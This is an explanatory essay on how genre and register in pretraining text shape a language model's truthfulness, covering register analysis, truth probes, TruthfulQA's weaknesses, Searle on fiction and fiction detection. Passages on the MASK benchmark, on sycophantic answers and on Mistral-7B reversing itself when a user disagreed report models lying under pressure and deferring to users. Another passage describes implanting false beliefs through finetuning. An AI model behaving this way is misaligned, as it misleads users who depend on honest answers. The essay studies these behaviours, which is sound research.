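# How genre and register in pretraining data shape a language model's stance toward truth

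## Registers, pretraining and truthfulness: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, including encyclopedias, news, advertising, forum threads, novels and jokes. Linguists call these varieties of text registers or genres. People read them differently: hardly anyone reads a novel as a factual account, and most readers discount the claims in an advertisement. Researchers want to know whether a language model learns to make the same distinctions, and whether the mix and labelling of its training text change what it later presents as true.

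The invented claim that Lake Orra never freezes could appear in four kinds of text. An encyclopedia entry reads "Warm springs feed Lake Orra, which never freezes." A hotel advertises winter swimming at "the lake that never freezes!" The narrator of a novel mentions that Lake Orra never freezes. A satirical newspaper runs the headline "Lake Orra Never Freezes, Confirms Man Standing On It." The encyclopedist presents the claim as true and commits to it, which makes it a *sincere assertion*. The hotelier also presents it as true, but has a financial motive for doing so. The novelist makes no claim about any real lake, and the satirist means that the lake does freeze.

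A system that only predicts the next word can learn from all four texts that "freezes" tends to follow "never" in text about Lake Orra. The satire strengthens that association as much as the encyclopedia does. But the texts continue differently. A depth in metres follows the encyclopedia sentence, a price per night follows the advertisement, and a quotation from a made-up official follows the headline. A system can predict these continuations more easily if it can tell the sort of text from the wording, so prediction rewards learning about registers but does not directly reward any conclusion about the lake.

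### Pretraining and what follows it

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that really came next. The sum is small when the model gave the actual text a high probability. In the plain version of this objective a token from a hoax counts exactly as much as a token from a textbook.

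Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Finetuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use finetuning, usually along with ratings of the model's answers, to turn a base model into a *chat model* that replies to users as an assistant. Many papers call all training after pretraining *post-training*.

The *data mixture* is the proportion in which different kinds of text enter training. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different parts of a large English web collection that an automatic classifier had sorted by register. They report about 695 billion tokens of informational description, such as wikis; 545 billion of narrative, mainly news and blogs; 421 billion from advertising and commercial sites; 416 billion of opinion; 314 billion from discussion forums; and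 20 billion of song lyrics and poems. The counts overlap because a document can carry two labels. None of the nine main labels is for fiction or satire.

### Register and its neighbours

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a language variety that goes with a particular situation of use, including the purposes people have in it. Describing a register means describing the situation, the linguistic features that are common in it, and why those features suit it. Conversation is full of *I*, *you* and questions because the speakers are interacting directly. News reporters, who address nobody in particular, rarely need them. The difference is in how often these features appear, since news reports do contain pronouns and very few registers have a word or construction found nowhere else. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections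 of medical papers.

*Genre*, as Biber and Conrad use the word, concerns the conventional form of a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once in a text. *Style* covers the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. *Topic* is what a text is about; a leaflet, a poem and a court ruling can all be about the same lake. A *web domain* is the address a page comes from, and a single newspaper's domain may carry reports, editorials, horoscopes and paid promotion. Myntti and colleagues point out that people in language technology mostly write "genre" where corpus linguists write "register".

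Biber and Conrad treat the situation as more basic than the wording, because people find themselves in a conversation and then talk accordingly. A language model in pretraining gets only the wording and has to infer the situation from it, including whether the writer is sincere. Someone parodying a news report deliberately copies the wording of news, so the inference is weakest when a reader most needs it.

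### Biber's multidimensional analysis

In the 1980s, the linguist Douglas Biber developed the standard way to measure register. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) summarises the original study, which measured 67 linguistic features across 15 written and 6 spoken registers of English.

The analyst first counts how often each feature occurs per thousand words in each text. These rates can't be compared directly across features, because nouns occur hundreds of times per thousand words and hedges such as *maybe* only about once. The analyst therefore standardises each rate by subtracting the feature's mean across the collection and dividing by its standard deviation, z = (F − μ)/σ. For any feature, a score of +1 then means one standard deviation above that feature's mean.

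The next step is factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together. Each factor gives every feature a weight between −1 and 1, as *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) explains. Features with opposite signs tend not to occur together. The analyst works out what communicative function the grouped features share and calls the result a dimension. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its standardised scores for the dimension's positive features minus the sum for the negative ones. A register's score is the average over its texts.

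Biber's first dimension runs from *involved* to *informational* production. The example below uses four of its features. The means and standard deviations come from *Conversation and speech in American English*, a teaching unit on the Lancaster University website, but the two texts and their counts are invented.

| Feature, per 1,000 words | Sign | Mean | Standard deviation | Forum post: count (z) | Encyclopedia entry: count (z) |
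|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs (*know*, *feel*) | + | 13.08 | 8.50 | 25 (+1.40) | 5 (−0.95) |
| Contractions | + | 11.04 | 15.72 | 34 (+1.46) | 0 (−0.70) |
| Nouns | − | 209.61 | 71.20 | 150 (−0.84) | 290 (+1.13) |
| Prepositions | − | 95.02 | 31.70 | 60 (−1.10) | 125 (+0.95) |

The forum post scores 1.40 + 1.46 + 0.84 + 1.10 = 4.80, because subtracting a negative number adds it. The encyclopedia entry scores −0.95 − 0.70 − 1.13 − 0.95 = −3.73. Scores spread much more widely with the full set of features. In Biber's data, face-to-face conversation averages about +35, general fiction averages near zero, and academic prose and press reportage both average around −15. Register accounts for 84% of the variation in these scores.

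The second dimension separates *narrative* from other text. Past tense verbs, third-person pronouns, perfect forms such as *had gone*, and verbs of communication such as *said* raise a text's score on this dimension. All kinds of fiction score high, while academic prose and broadcasts score low. Biber and Egbert report that these two dimensions reappear in nearly every such study, in languages as different as Korean and Somali.

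Another original dimension is *overt expression of persuasion*. Its features are infinitives, predictions with *will* or *would*, obligations with *must* or *should*, verbs such as *urge* and *recommend*, clauses with *if* or *unless*, and split auxiliaries (*you're just saying that*). In the Lancaster unit's small sample, public speeches scored +1.33 and academic prose +0.32. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) applies the same six-dimension scheme to machine-written English, with neutral exposition as the opposite of persuasion.

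None of the scheme's dimensions measures truth or sincerity, and the persuasion dimension covers only overt persuasion. The hotel's slogan about the lake that never freezes persuades by looking like information, but it adds nothing to a persuasion score because it contains no modal verb, no *if* and no verb of urging.

### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is *truthful* if what it states is true, which one checks against the world. It is *honest* if it states only what it believes, which one can check only by finding out what it believes. The paper recommends truthfulness as the public standard, partly because this avoids having to settle what "belief" means for a machine. It also identifies a loophole in the honesty standard. If training rewards some falsehood and the only check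 is for honesty, the system that does best is one that has come to believe the falsehood.

*Accuracy* is the match between belief and fact. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure it separately from honesty. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. Then they give the model a task that creates a motive to say otherwise, such as writing a press statement for an embarrassed client, and record a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models of that time, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

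*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) criticizes this notion of honesty as overly thin and ties the norms of honesty to a speaker's social role, which nobody has properly specified for AI systems. This objection matters wherever register is concerned, since a novelist who writes falsehoods is not being dishonest. Still, experimenters can test the thin version, and it is what "honesty" usually means in the experimental literature on language models.

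### Three parts of a stance toward truth

It is easy to ask whether a model "believes" the hotel's slogan and hard to say what would count as an answer. Three separate measurements are available, and together they make up what one can call the model's stance toward truth:

- *Default assertion* is what the model states as true when the prompt does not ask for fiction, irony or advocacy.
- *Absorption* is the degree to which the model treats a claim from its training text as true when someone later asks it about the world.
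- *Internal truth representation* is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, from which a researcher can read off whether a statement is true.

Suppose the training text contained a thousand copies of the slogan that the lake never freezes and one hydrologist's account of thick January ice. Asked for a paragraph about the lake, the model writes that it never freezes, which is a false default assertion. But when asked in several ways whether skaters could use the lake in January, it says they could, so it has absorbed little of the slogan. And while it processes the slogan, its activations show the pattern that usually goes with false statements. Absorption and internal representation can differ too. After finetuning on documents written as if the lake never froze, a model might answer every question accordingly while its activations still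 show the old pattern.

Researchers read a model's activations with a *probe*. To build one, a researcher feeds the model statements already labelled true or false, records the activations h at one layer (one stage of the computation), and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a probe, which classified clear-cut statements with 94% accuracy using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

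A good score does not prove that the probe has found truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an old warning that probes may pick up features that merely correlate with truth in their training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on plain affirmative statements in early layers labelled almost all negated statements the wrong way round, but probes in the middle layers did not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the physical world, transferred well to others, including facts inside stories ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe that marks that sentence as true is not detecting truth about the real world. The same probes were nearly useless on answers that a model had changed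 to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The three measurements have disagreed in experiments. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It said yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%, although its internal states held the right verdict until the last step. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 82%. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a 53-point gap. The probe and the answers do disagree, but the size of that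 gap means little, because a system can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes finetuning a model on machine-written documents that promote a false claim, each headed by a notice that its content is false. The notices made the model absorb egregious claims less strongly but made no difference for plausible ones, even though a human reader would take such a notice into account.

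### TruthfulQA and its weaknesses

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the usual test of default assertion. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories from health to conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The questions target *imitative falsehoods*, which the paper defines as false answers that are likely given the training text. Better learning should fix a model's mistakes in multiplication, but it should make imitative falsehoods more common, because the model gets better at predicting what people write.

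Some of these falsehoods are claims from one register repeated in another. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered a question about what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. Its answer to a question about a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life" was to invite the vampire in and then use a stake. The scoring standard is literal truth about the real world, so claims that hold only within a tradition or belief system count as false.

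In the original 2021 results, the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for the human baseline (a single participant). Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about glass, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. To rule out awkward phrasing as the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those versions. This is good evidence that these models' false answers came from imitating their training text.

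The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now score highest and that even base models seem to improve with size. Base models still score lower than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for a good part of the improvement.

TruthfulQA has several faults as a measure of truthfulness. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that never answered a question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Only 21% of the best early model's answers were both true and informative. The questions are short and general, and the benchmark doesn't cover long texts or extended conversation. Ren and colleagues also object that benchmarks of this type mostly measure accuracy, although developers have presented the scores as evidence of honesty.

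The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which many papers use because it is easy to score, has a worse problem. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions, because the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another and the odd one out was a good guess. The benchmark's creators replaced the format with one true and one false answer per question. They found that models' relative scores stayed much the same, which suggests that few had been relying on this pattern.

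Surface features also help identify the true answers in the new format. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. Without access to the questions or any factual knowledge, it picked out the true answers 68.9% of the time. It relied mostly on negation. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no".

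The true answers in TruthfulQA tend to share the register of someone debunking a myth. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to sound like a fact-checking column, regardless of what it had learned about the topics. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs most affected by this flaw and kept 476 of 790. The surface classifier does little better than chance on the remaining pairs. The ranking of 14 models stayed close to the original (rank correlation 0.915), so the flaw probably affects comparisons between models less than it affects individual scores.

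## Telling sincere assertion from persuasion, fiction and irony

"Lake Orra never freezes" has the same content in an encyclopedia, a hotel brochure, a novel and a satirical headline. The writers differ in what they are doing with that content, which philosophers of language call the *force* of an utterance. A language model has only the wording, so whether it can recover the force depends on how closely force and wording are linked. Philosophers have argued about that link for decades, and more recently researchers have measured part of it.

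### Four things a writer can do with a sentence

An *assertion* is a claim that something is the case. Many philosophers define it by the commitment a speaker takes on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes two versions of that idea. In one version, people who assert something accept that others may blame them if it turns out to be false. In the other, they take on a duty to give reasons when somebody challenges the claim, or else to withdraw it. The American philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, lists four rules for assertion, each with its own way of going wrong:

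1. The speaker commits to the truth of the claim. If it is false, the speaker was mistaken.
2. The speaker can offer evidence or reasons. Someone who has none had no business making the claim.
3. The claim is not already obvious to speaker and hearer. If it is, there was no point in making it.
4. The speaker commits to believing the claim. Someone who does not believe it is lying.

Commitment comes in degrees. "Perhaps the lake never freezes" commits the writer to less than the plain sentence does, and "I know the lake never freezes" to more. Language models do not handle these gradations well. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions of certainty that match the strength of the evidence. The models' performance was limited and not robust. (In spite of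 its title, the study is about words for uncertainty and does not test whether models can tell fiction from fact.)

A text can be both persuasive and sincere, because persuading and asserting are different kinds of act. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, called asserting, asking and warning *illocutionary acts*, which a speaker performs in saying the words. He called convincing and frightening *perlocutionary acts*, because they depend on how the hearer reacts. A persuasive text is one whose writer aims to make the reader believe or do something. The philosopher C. S. Peirce even held that every assertion involves an effort to make someone believe it. In advertising, however, the writer may want readers to believe a claim without being committed to its truth, and would then have written the same sentence whether or not it was true.

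For Searle, *fiction* is pretended assertion. Novelists pretend without deceiving anyone, like a man who pretends to be President Nixon in a game of charades, and unlike one who does so to get past the Secret Service. Manuel García-Carpintero defends a different analysis, taken from Gregory Currie, in which the novelist performs a real speech act of a special kind, uttering something with the intention of putting an audience in a position to make believe that it is so. On both accounts, a novelist who writes that Lake Orra never freezes has made no commitment about any lake.

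With *irony*, a speaker says one thing and means another, often the reverse, and relies on the hearer to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy." Irony differs from fiction because the satirist, unlike the novelist, is making a claim about the world. A reader who ignores everything in a satirical newspaper will avoid some false beliefs but will also miss what the satirist meant. To learn from the headline about the man standing on Lake Orra, a model would have to reverse it. Satire usually contains some fiction too, such as the invented man on the ice.

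### Register does not settle the speech act

Several kinds of text show that one register can carry more than one speech act, so recognising the register is not always enough for a model to interpret a sentence correctly.

Historical novels contain many true sentences that their authors would stand by, so a model that learned to disbelieve whatever novels contain would lose a good deal of accurate geography and history. Searle proposes identifying an author's commitments by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made a mistake if Sherlock Holmes and Watson take a geographically impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, but not if Dr Watson never existed. These commitments vary with the type of fiction. A character in a science fiction novel can cross space in a microsecond without any error by the author, but Holmes cannot. Novels can also contain outright assertions.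 Searle reads the opening of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, as Tolstoy's own sincere claim, which is part of the novel but not part of the story.

Much of what a news report contains is not the reporter's own claim. Searle's example of sincere assertion is a 1972 *New York Times* article, which reports that a group of officials had rejected an idea of President Nixon's about local taxes. The reporter is responsible for being right that they rejected it, but she takes no position on whether the idea was bad. An accurate report can even consist largely of quoted sentences that are false.

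An advertisement can be sincere. If warm springs do keep Lake Orra free of ice all winter, the hotelier who advertises this believes it, has evidence for it and would have to answer to angry guests if it were wrong. The advertisement therefore meets the rules for assertion as fully as the encyclopedia does. A financial motive gives readers a reason to check the claim, but the claim is still an assertion.

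Deadpan satire keeps every surface feature of the register it mocks. If a satirical piece about swimming in Lake Orra mentions a man standing on the ice, that detail reveals the joke. The headline "Lake Orra Safe for Winter Swimming, Hotel Confirms" contains no clue, so only a reader who already knows the lake is frozen will find it funny.

In a few minutes of a sermon, a preacher may tell a parable, which is fiction with a serious point, make a historical claim, profess a belief and urge the congregation to give to the poor. Some material does not fit these categories. *Fictional vs. Factual Narration*, an entry in a handbook of narrative theory, discusses the objection that myths, often a society's most important narratives, do not fit a division into fact and fiction. The entry replies that all human communities nevertheless seem to separate serious talk from playful pretence.

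Register describes a document or a large part of one, but writers commit to the truth of particular sentences. Knowing the register can at best help a model estimate how likely a given sentence is to be a sincere assertion. That is still useful to a model that learns statistically.

### Searle's argument that no textual property makes a text fiction

Searle makes a stronger claim than that registers are mixed. He holds that nothing in the text itself, whether grammar or meaning, makes it fiction. To reach this conclusion he compares the newspaper article with the opening of *The Red and the Green*, a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a lieutenant potters about a garden near Dublin in 1916. Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

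1. Words in a novel have their ordinary meanings. If they did not, nobody could read a novel without learning the language again.
2. The type of act that a sentence normally performs depends on its meaning. A plain declarative sentence normally makes an assertion.
3. Murdoch therefore cannot be performing some special act of storytelling in place of assertion. That would require her sentences to have special meanings, which step 1 rules out.
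4. But she is not asserting either. She has no commitment to the lieutenant's existence, owes nobody evidence for it and is not lying if she disbelieves it.
5. She is therefore pretending to assert, with no intention to deceive.
6. Pretending requires intention, because nobody can pretend to do something without meaning to pretend.
7. So whether a text is fiction depends on what its author intended.
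8. The visible part of the act, producing the sentences, is the same in pretended and in real assertion. No property of the sentences can therefore make the difference.

Searle describes the rules of assertion as vertical because they connect words to the world. The conventions of fiction are horizontal and cut those connections, so an author can pretend to assert things without changing what the words mean or taking on the normal commitments. Someone who had never learned these conventions would mistake novels for lies. Lying needs no separate conventions because it only breaks an existing rule of assertion.

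Steps 2 and 3 are the weakest part of the argument. People regularly use the same words for different acts. "The ice over there is very thin", for example, can be a plain report or a warning. An author might likewise use ordinary declarative sentences to invite make-believe, which is how García-Carpintero and Currie understand fiction. But rejecting these steps does little to weaken the conclusion, because the invitation to make believe also depends on what the author intends. On this account too, the same paragraph could be fiction from one writer and a report from another.

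Step 8 has a different problem in that its wording is ambiguous. Searle writes that no textual property "will identify" a text as fiction. This could mean that no such property makes a text fiction, or that none can help a reader find out whether it is. The argument supports only the first reading. Searle also remarks that readers have no difficulty recognising works of fiction, so he can hardly have meant that texts contain no evidence of whether they are fiction.

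### How well classifiers detect fiction

Texts contain a great deal of evidence about whether they are fiction. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, cite Searle's paper as a claim that fiction lacks distinctive features, and test how detectable fiction is. For whole books and longer passages, they counted how often words fell into about 40 broad classes of meaning, such as nouns for body parts, nouns for groups and verbs of perception. They trained a standard classifier (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) on these frequencies alone, without information about word order or plot. The table gives some of their scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the classifier's "fiction" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the real fiction that it finds.

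| Fiction | Nonfiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Books published since 2001 | Nonfiction books from the same years | 0.973 |
| Third-person novels | Biographies | 0.987 |
| First-person novels | Memoirs | 0.964 |
| Fan fiction | Stories told as true on Reddit | 0.998 |
| Pages from a large digital library | Nonfiction pages from the same library | 0.886 |

The comparison of first-person novels with memoirs is the most relevant to Searle's argument. In both, an "I" recounts events, but the novelist is pretending to be somebody who makes assertions. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly. Much of the difference across the collections was in references to physical experience, because novels often mention eyes, hands, touching and looking, while nonfiction refers more to groups and acts. The difference also goes back to the nineteenth century, since a classifier trained on pages from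 that period reached 90% accuracy on later ones.

Piper and Zhou finetuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell fiction from nonfiction, using 5,000 short passages split equally between the two. The model reached an F1 of 0.80 with a single sentence and 0.90 with five. The single-sentence score is surprisingly high, since many sentences in novels, such as "He got up at seven", could also appear in nonfiction.

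Results for Norwegian support the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) wanted to add fiction and nonfiction to a model's training data separately, but the library records often lacked a genre. They filled in the missing genres with a classifier that turns each book into a list of numbers and predicts the genre from it, and they report 98% accuracy. About three quarters of the books in their final collection are nonfiction, so always guessing "nonfiction" would score about 75% on a sample with the same proportions. Whole books also give a classifier far more evidence than five sentences do.

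### Why correlates do not refute Searle, and why a model may not need more

Vocabulary can be good evidence that a text is fiction without being what makes it fiction. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose measles from the rash with high accuracy, although the virus is what makes the illness measles, and a patient can have it without the rash. Verbs of perception are a good sign of fiction because authors who set out to tell an invented story usually follow a character closely through physical events, but a memoirist can write in the same manner without writing a novel.

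We can test a claim about what constitutes fiction by keeping a text's purpose fixed and changing its features. An experiment by Piper and Zhou comes close to this. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for 100 ordinary short stories, then for 100 that were explicitly made up but contained many historical dates, followed invented social groups instead of individuals and did not describe anyone's body. A classifier trained on pages from contemporary books labelled 67.5% of the first set as fiction and none of the second. Both requests plainly called for fiction, and only the features that usually accompany it differed. It is doubtful that a language model has intentions in Searle's sense, but here the person making the request supplied the fictional purpose.

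Piper and Zhou are more optimistic. When they trained the classifier on folk tales instead of modern fiction, it labelled nearly all the stories correctly, including the disguised ones. They conclude that such stories are still detectable given the right training data, and that GPT-4's default kind of story draws heavily on the folk tale. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test contained only fiction, so a classifier that labelled anything unlike a modern nonfiction book as fiction would also have been right every time.

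During pretraining, a model may need only the correlates of an author's intention. Predicting the next word requires only probabilities, so a model that assigns a 90% probability to a text being a novel can favor continuations that suit a novel, and revise that estimate as more of the text comes in. The author's intention affects the prediction only through the words that the author goes on to write. If an invented story has all the features of a news report from beginning to end, treating it as news doesn't make the model's predictions worse, but it can lead to wrong answers when somebody later asks the model about the events.

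High scores on balanced tests also overstate how well a detector would sort web text, because most web text is not fiction. Suppose 5% of the passages in a collection are fiction. At Piper and Zhou's five-sentence figures (precision 0.89, recall 0.91), a detector would find 91% of those passages. It would also flag about 11% of the nonfiction, and since there is far more nonfiction, roughly seven in ten flagged passages would be nonfiction. The real error rate would probably be lower, because web text includes material such as price lists, which are easier than memoirs to tell from novels. Still, someone who wanted to remove or mark fiction in a large web collection could not rely on the scores from balanced tests.

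### Register labels for the whole web

Separating novels from biographies is a narrower task than labelling everything on the web. Myntti and colleagues sort their data by register using a scheme from CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English. The scheme has nine main registers: narrative, informational description, opinion, interactive discussion, how-to and instructions, informational persuasion, lyrical, spoken and machine-translated text. Its finer level has 25, including news reports, recipes, reviews and descriptions meant to sell something.

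Classifiers for this scheme are *multi-label*. They compute a separate probability for each register and assign every label whose probability passes a threshold, so a document can receive two labels or none. This suits the web, where many documents are hybrids. For example, a travel blog post that recounts a week at a lake and then recommends the hotel is both narrative and opinion. The classifiers come close to the level at which human annotators agree with each other. This is a strong result, but it also shows the limits of the task, because people disagree about where a personal blog stops being a narrative and becomes an opinion piece, and no classifier can be more accurate than the labels used to judge it.

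*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a labelling system built for choosing pretraining data. The system instead gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Format covers style, intent and venue, so it is the system's closest equivalent to register. When a page mixes formats, the labeller must choose the most prominent one, so the travel blog would be a Personal Blog. A very large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a small classifier on those labels, then used it to label a collection of 200 billion tokens.

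On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, about four fifths of the total, the small classifier matched its format label 91.8% of the time. This measures agreement with another model, not with people. Agreement fell to 88.9% without the web address, so the address adds some information about format that the text lacks.

Wettig and colleagues also checked whether these categories would emerge without anyone defining them. They used a standard text-embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers, then grouped the pages by similarity into 24 clusters. The clusters matched the topics (0.46 on a scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical) far more closely than the formats (0.13). Pages about lakes ended up near other pages about lakes, whether they were encyclopedia entries or advertisements. A large language model may well represent format more clearly than this embedding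 model did, but the result gives reason to doubt that texts with the same communicative purpose will group together by themselves.

Some WebOrganizer definitions come closer than CORE's to describing sincerity and reliability. The definition of a Knowledge Article requires a neutral style and either a moderated platform or a reputable source. According to the notes, organisations' "About" pages can resemble Knowledge Articles but are unverified and may contain self-promotion. Knowledge Articles make up 3.6% of the collection and Product Pages 11.5%.

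The table below applies both sets of definitions to the hard cases from earlier. The assignments illustrate the definitions and do not come from either classifier.

| Text | CORE main register | WebOrganizer format |
|---|---|---|
| Historical novel | Narrative | Creative Writing |
| News report with a false quotation | Narrative | News Article |
| Sincere hotel advertisement | Informational persuasion | Product Page |
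| Deadpan satirical news story | Narrative | News Article or Creative Writing |
| Transcribed sermon | Opinion | Audio Transcript |

CORE's main registers group novels, news reports and satire under narrative because all three recount events. This grouping is reasonable for a linguist describing how people write, but it makes the label nearly useless for deciding what to believe. WebOrganizer separates novels from news, although its Creative Writing format also includes poems and song lyrics. Like CORE, it has no category for satire or irony. It places humour under the topic Entertainment, with celebrities and nightlife. That label would indicate to a model that a page is meant to amuse, but not whether its claims are true.

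### Satire and irony

Even a better scheme could not easily add the missing category for irony. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no conventional sign could guarantee that a speaker means what they say, because liars, jokers and actors would use it too. If encyclopedias marked every sincere sentence with a star, satirical encyclopedias would copy the star. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not everyone accepts this argument, but it fits satire well. Most novelists have no reason to hide that they are writing fiction, and their vocabulary makes it recognizable, but satirists deliberately copy another register. The disguised GPT-4 stories suggest how a detector that relies on vocabulary would perform on satire, although Piper and Zhou's collections include no separate set of it.

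Readers often recognise irony from what they know about the world. Someone who knows that Switzerland is neutral can tell that the remark about its foreign policy is ironic. A language model can do the same if it has already learned the fact from other texts. Irony is therefore easiest to detect when the model already knows the subject and has least to learn from the ironic text. If the subject is obscure, such as a small lake, a satirical article may be one of the few texts that mention it, so the model has little to compare it with. The remaining clues are absurdities within the article and the name of the publication.

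Scores for satire and irony detection can also be misleading. Researchers commonly label satire datasets by publisher, counting every article from a known satirical site as satire and every article from an ordinary newspaper as news. A classifier can then do well by learning the house style of a few sites, without detecting irony. A fair test uses publishers that did not appear in training. For irony datasets, researchers often collect posts with a tag such as #sarcasm, then remove the tag. The people who wrote these posts felt they needed a tag, so the posts may not resemble irony in general.

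Recognising the publisher could still be useful in pretraining. A model that had learned to discount a satirical site would avoid that site's false claims even if it didn't understand the jokes. But this would not help it recognise a single ironic comment in an otherwise serious forum.

### Recognising fiction and making use of it

Recognising that a text is fiction helps little if the model ignores this when it answers a question. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, found this problem in models of that time. They gave nine models 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, misconceptions and fiction, and asked about each in several ways, such as "Is this true?" and the same question with "in the real world" added. No model was perfectly consistent, and the researchers judged only two to give reasonably stable answers about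 what is true. Mistral-7B, a small open model, confirmed a claim about the consistency of Canadian butter when asked neutrally but denied it when the user said they believed it.

Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for stories in which a given statement is true. For the fictional statements, the stories all followed the same pattern. Unicorns, for example, do not exist until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. No model wrote about a world in which unicorns had always been ordinary animals. The researchers take this sameness as a sign that the models had no internal picture of a world that they could alter. It could equally mean that the models started from the real world and treated the statement as a surprise that the plot had to explain. With only twenty statements and four models, the study is too small to show which interpretation is right.

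*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested invented knowledge rather than stories. One model made up a scientific or scholarly concept and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, presenting the concept as real and marking one of the four options as correct. Another model saw only the question and had to answer it. The test used 13 models and 8,840 questions across 17 academic subjects. The questions have no true answers, so the answering models should do no better than chance (25%), but on average they chose the marked option 54% of the time. When the question writer had first composed a textbook-style paragraph about its concept, agreement rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

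Answer length explains part of this. For most of the question writers, the marked option was the longest of the four in more than half of the questions that came with a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would not reach 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers to 340 of the questions. Models with similar training data seem to have invented, and then recognised, the same kinds of plausible answer.

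Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell that the concepts were made up. They added a fifth option saying that the question had no answer because the concept does not exist. Separately, they showed the models the invented paragraphs and asked whether each one described a real concept. The models identified the paragraphs as invented much more often than they chose the fifth option when answering questions based on those paragraphs. The researchers conclude that models can spot fictional content when asked directly but often fail to use this knowledge in other tasks.

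The gap is probably real, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The models judged a full paragraph in one test and a short question in the other, and the paragraph offers more clues that something is wrong. The detection score also counts only "no" answers about invented paragraphs, so a model that tends to say "no" to everything would score well. The register of the question may matter too. An exam question normally presupposes that its subject exists, and very few of the thousands of exams in a model's training data contain questions that should be rejected. Answering an exam question is therefore weak evidence that the model believes the concept exists. A confident answer about a nonexistent drug does a user the same harm whether or not the model believes the drug is real.

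More recently, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied how fictional statements affect a model's judgments about real ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes their tests of 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They first recorded which true statements each model accepted as true. Then they put 100 other statements before the question and counted how many of the true statements the model no longer accepted. In one condition, the 100 statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In another, they used names the researchers had generated so that no model would have seen them before, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

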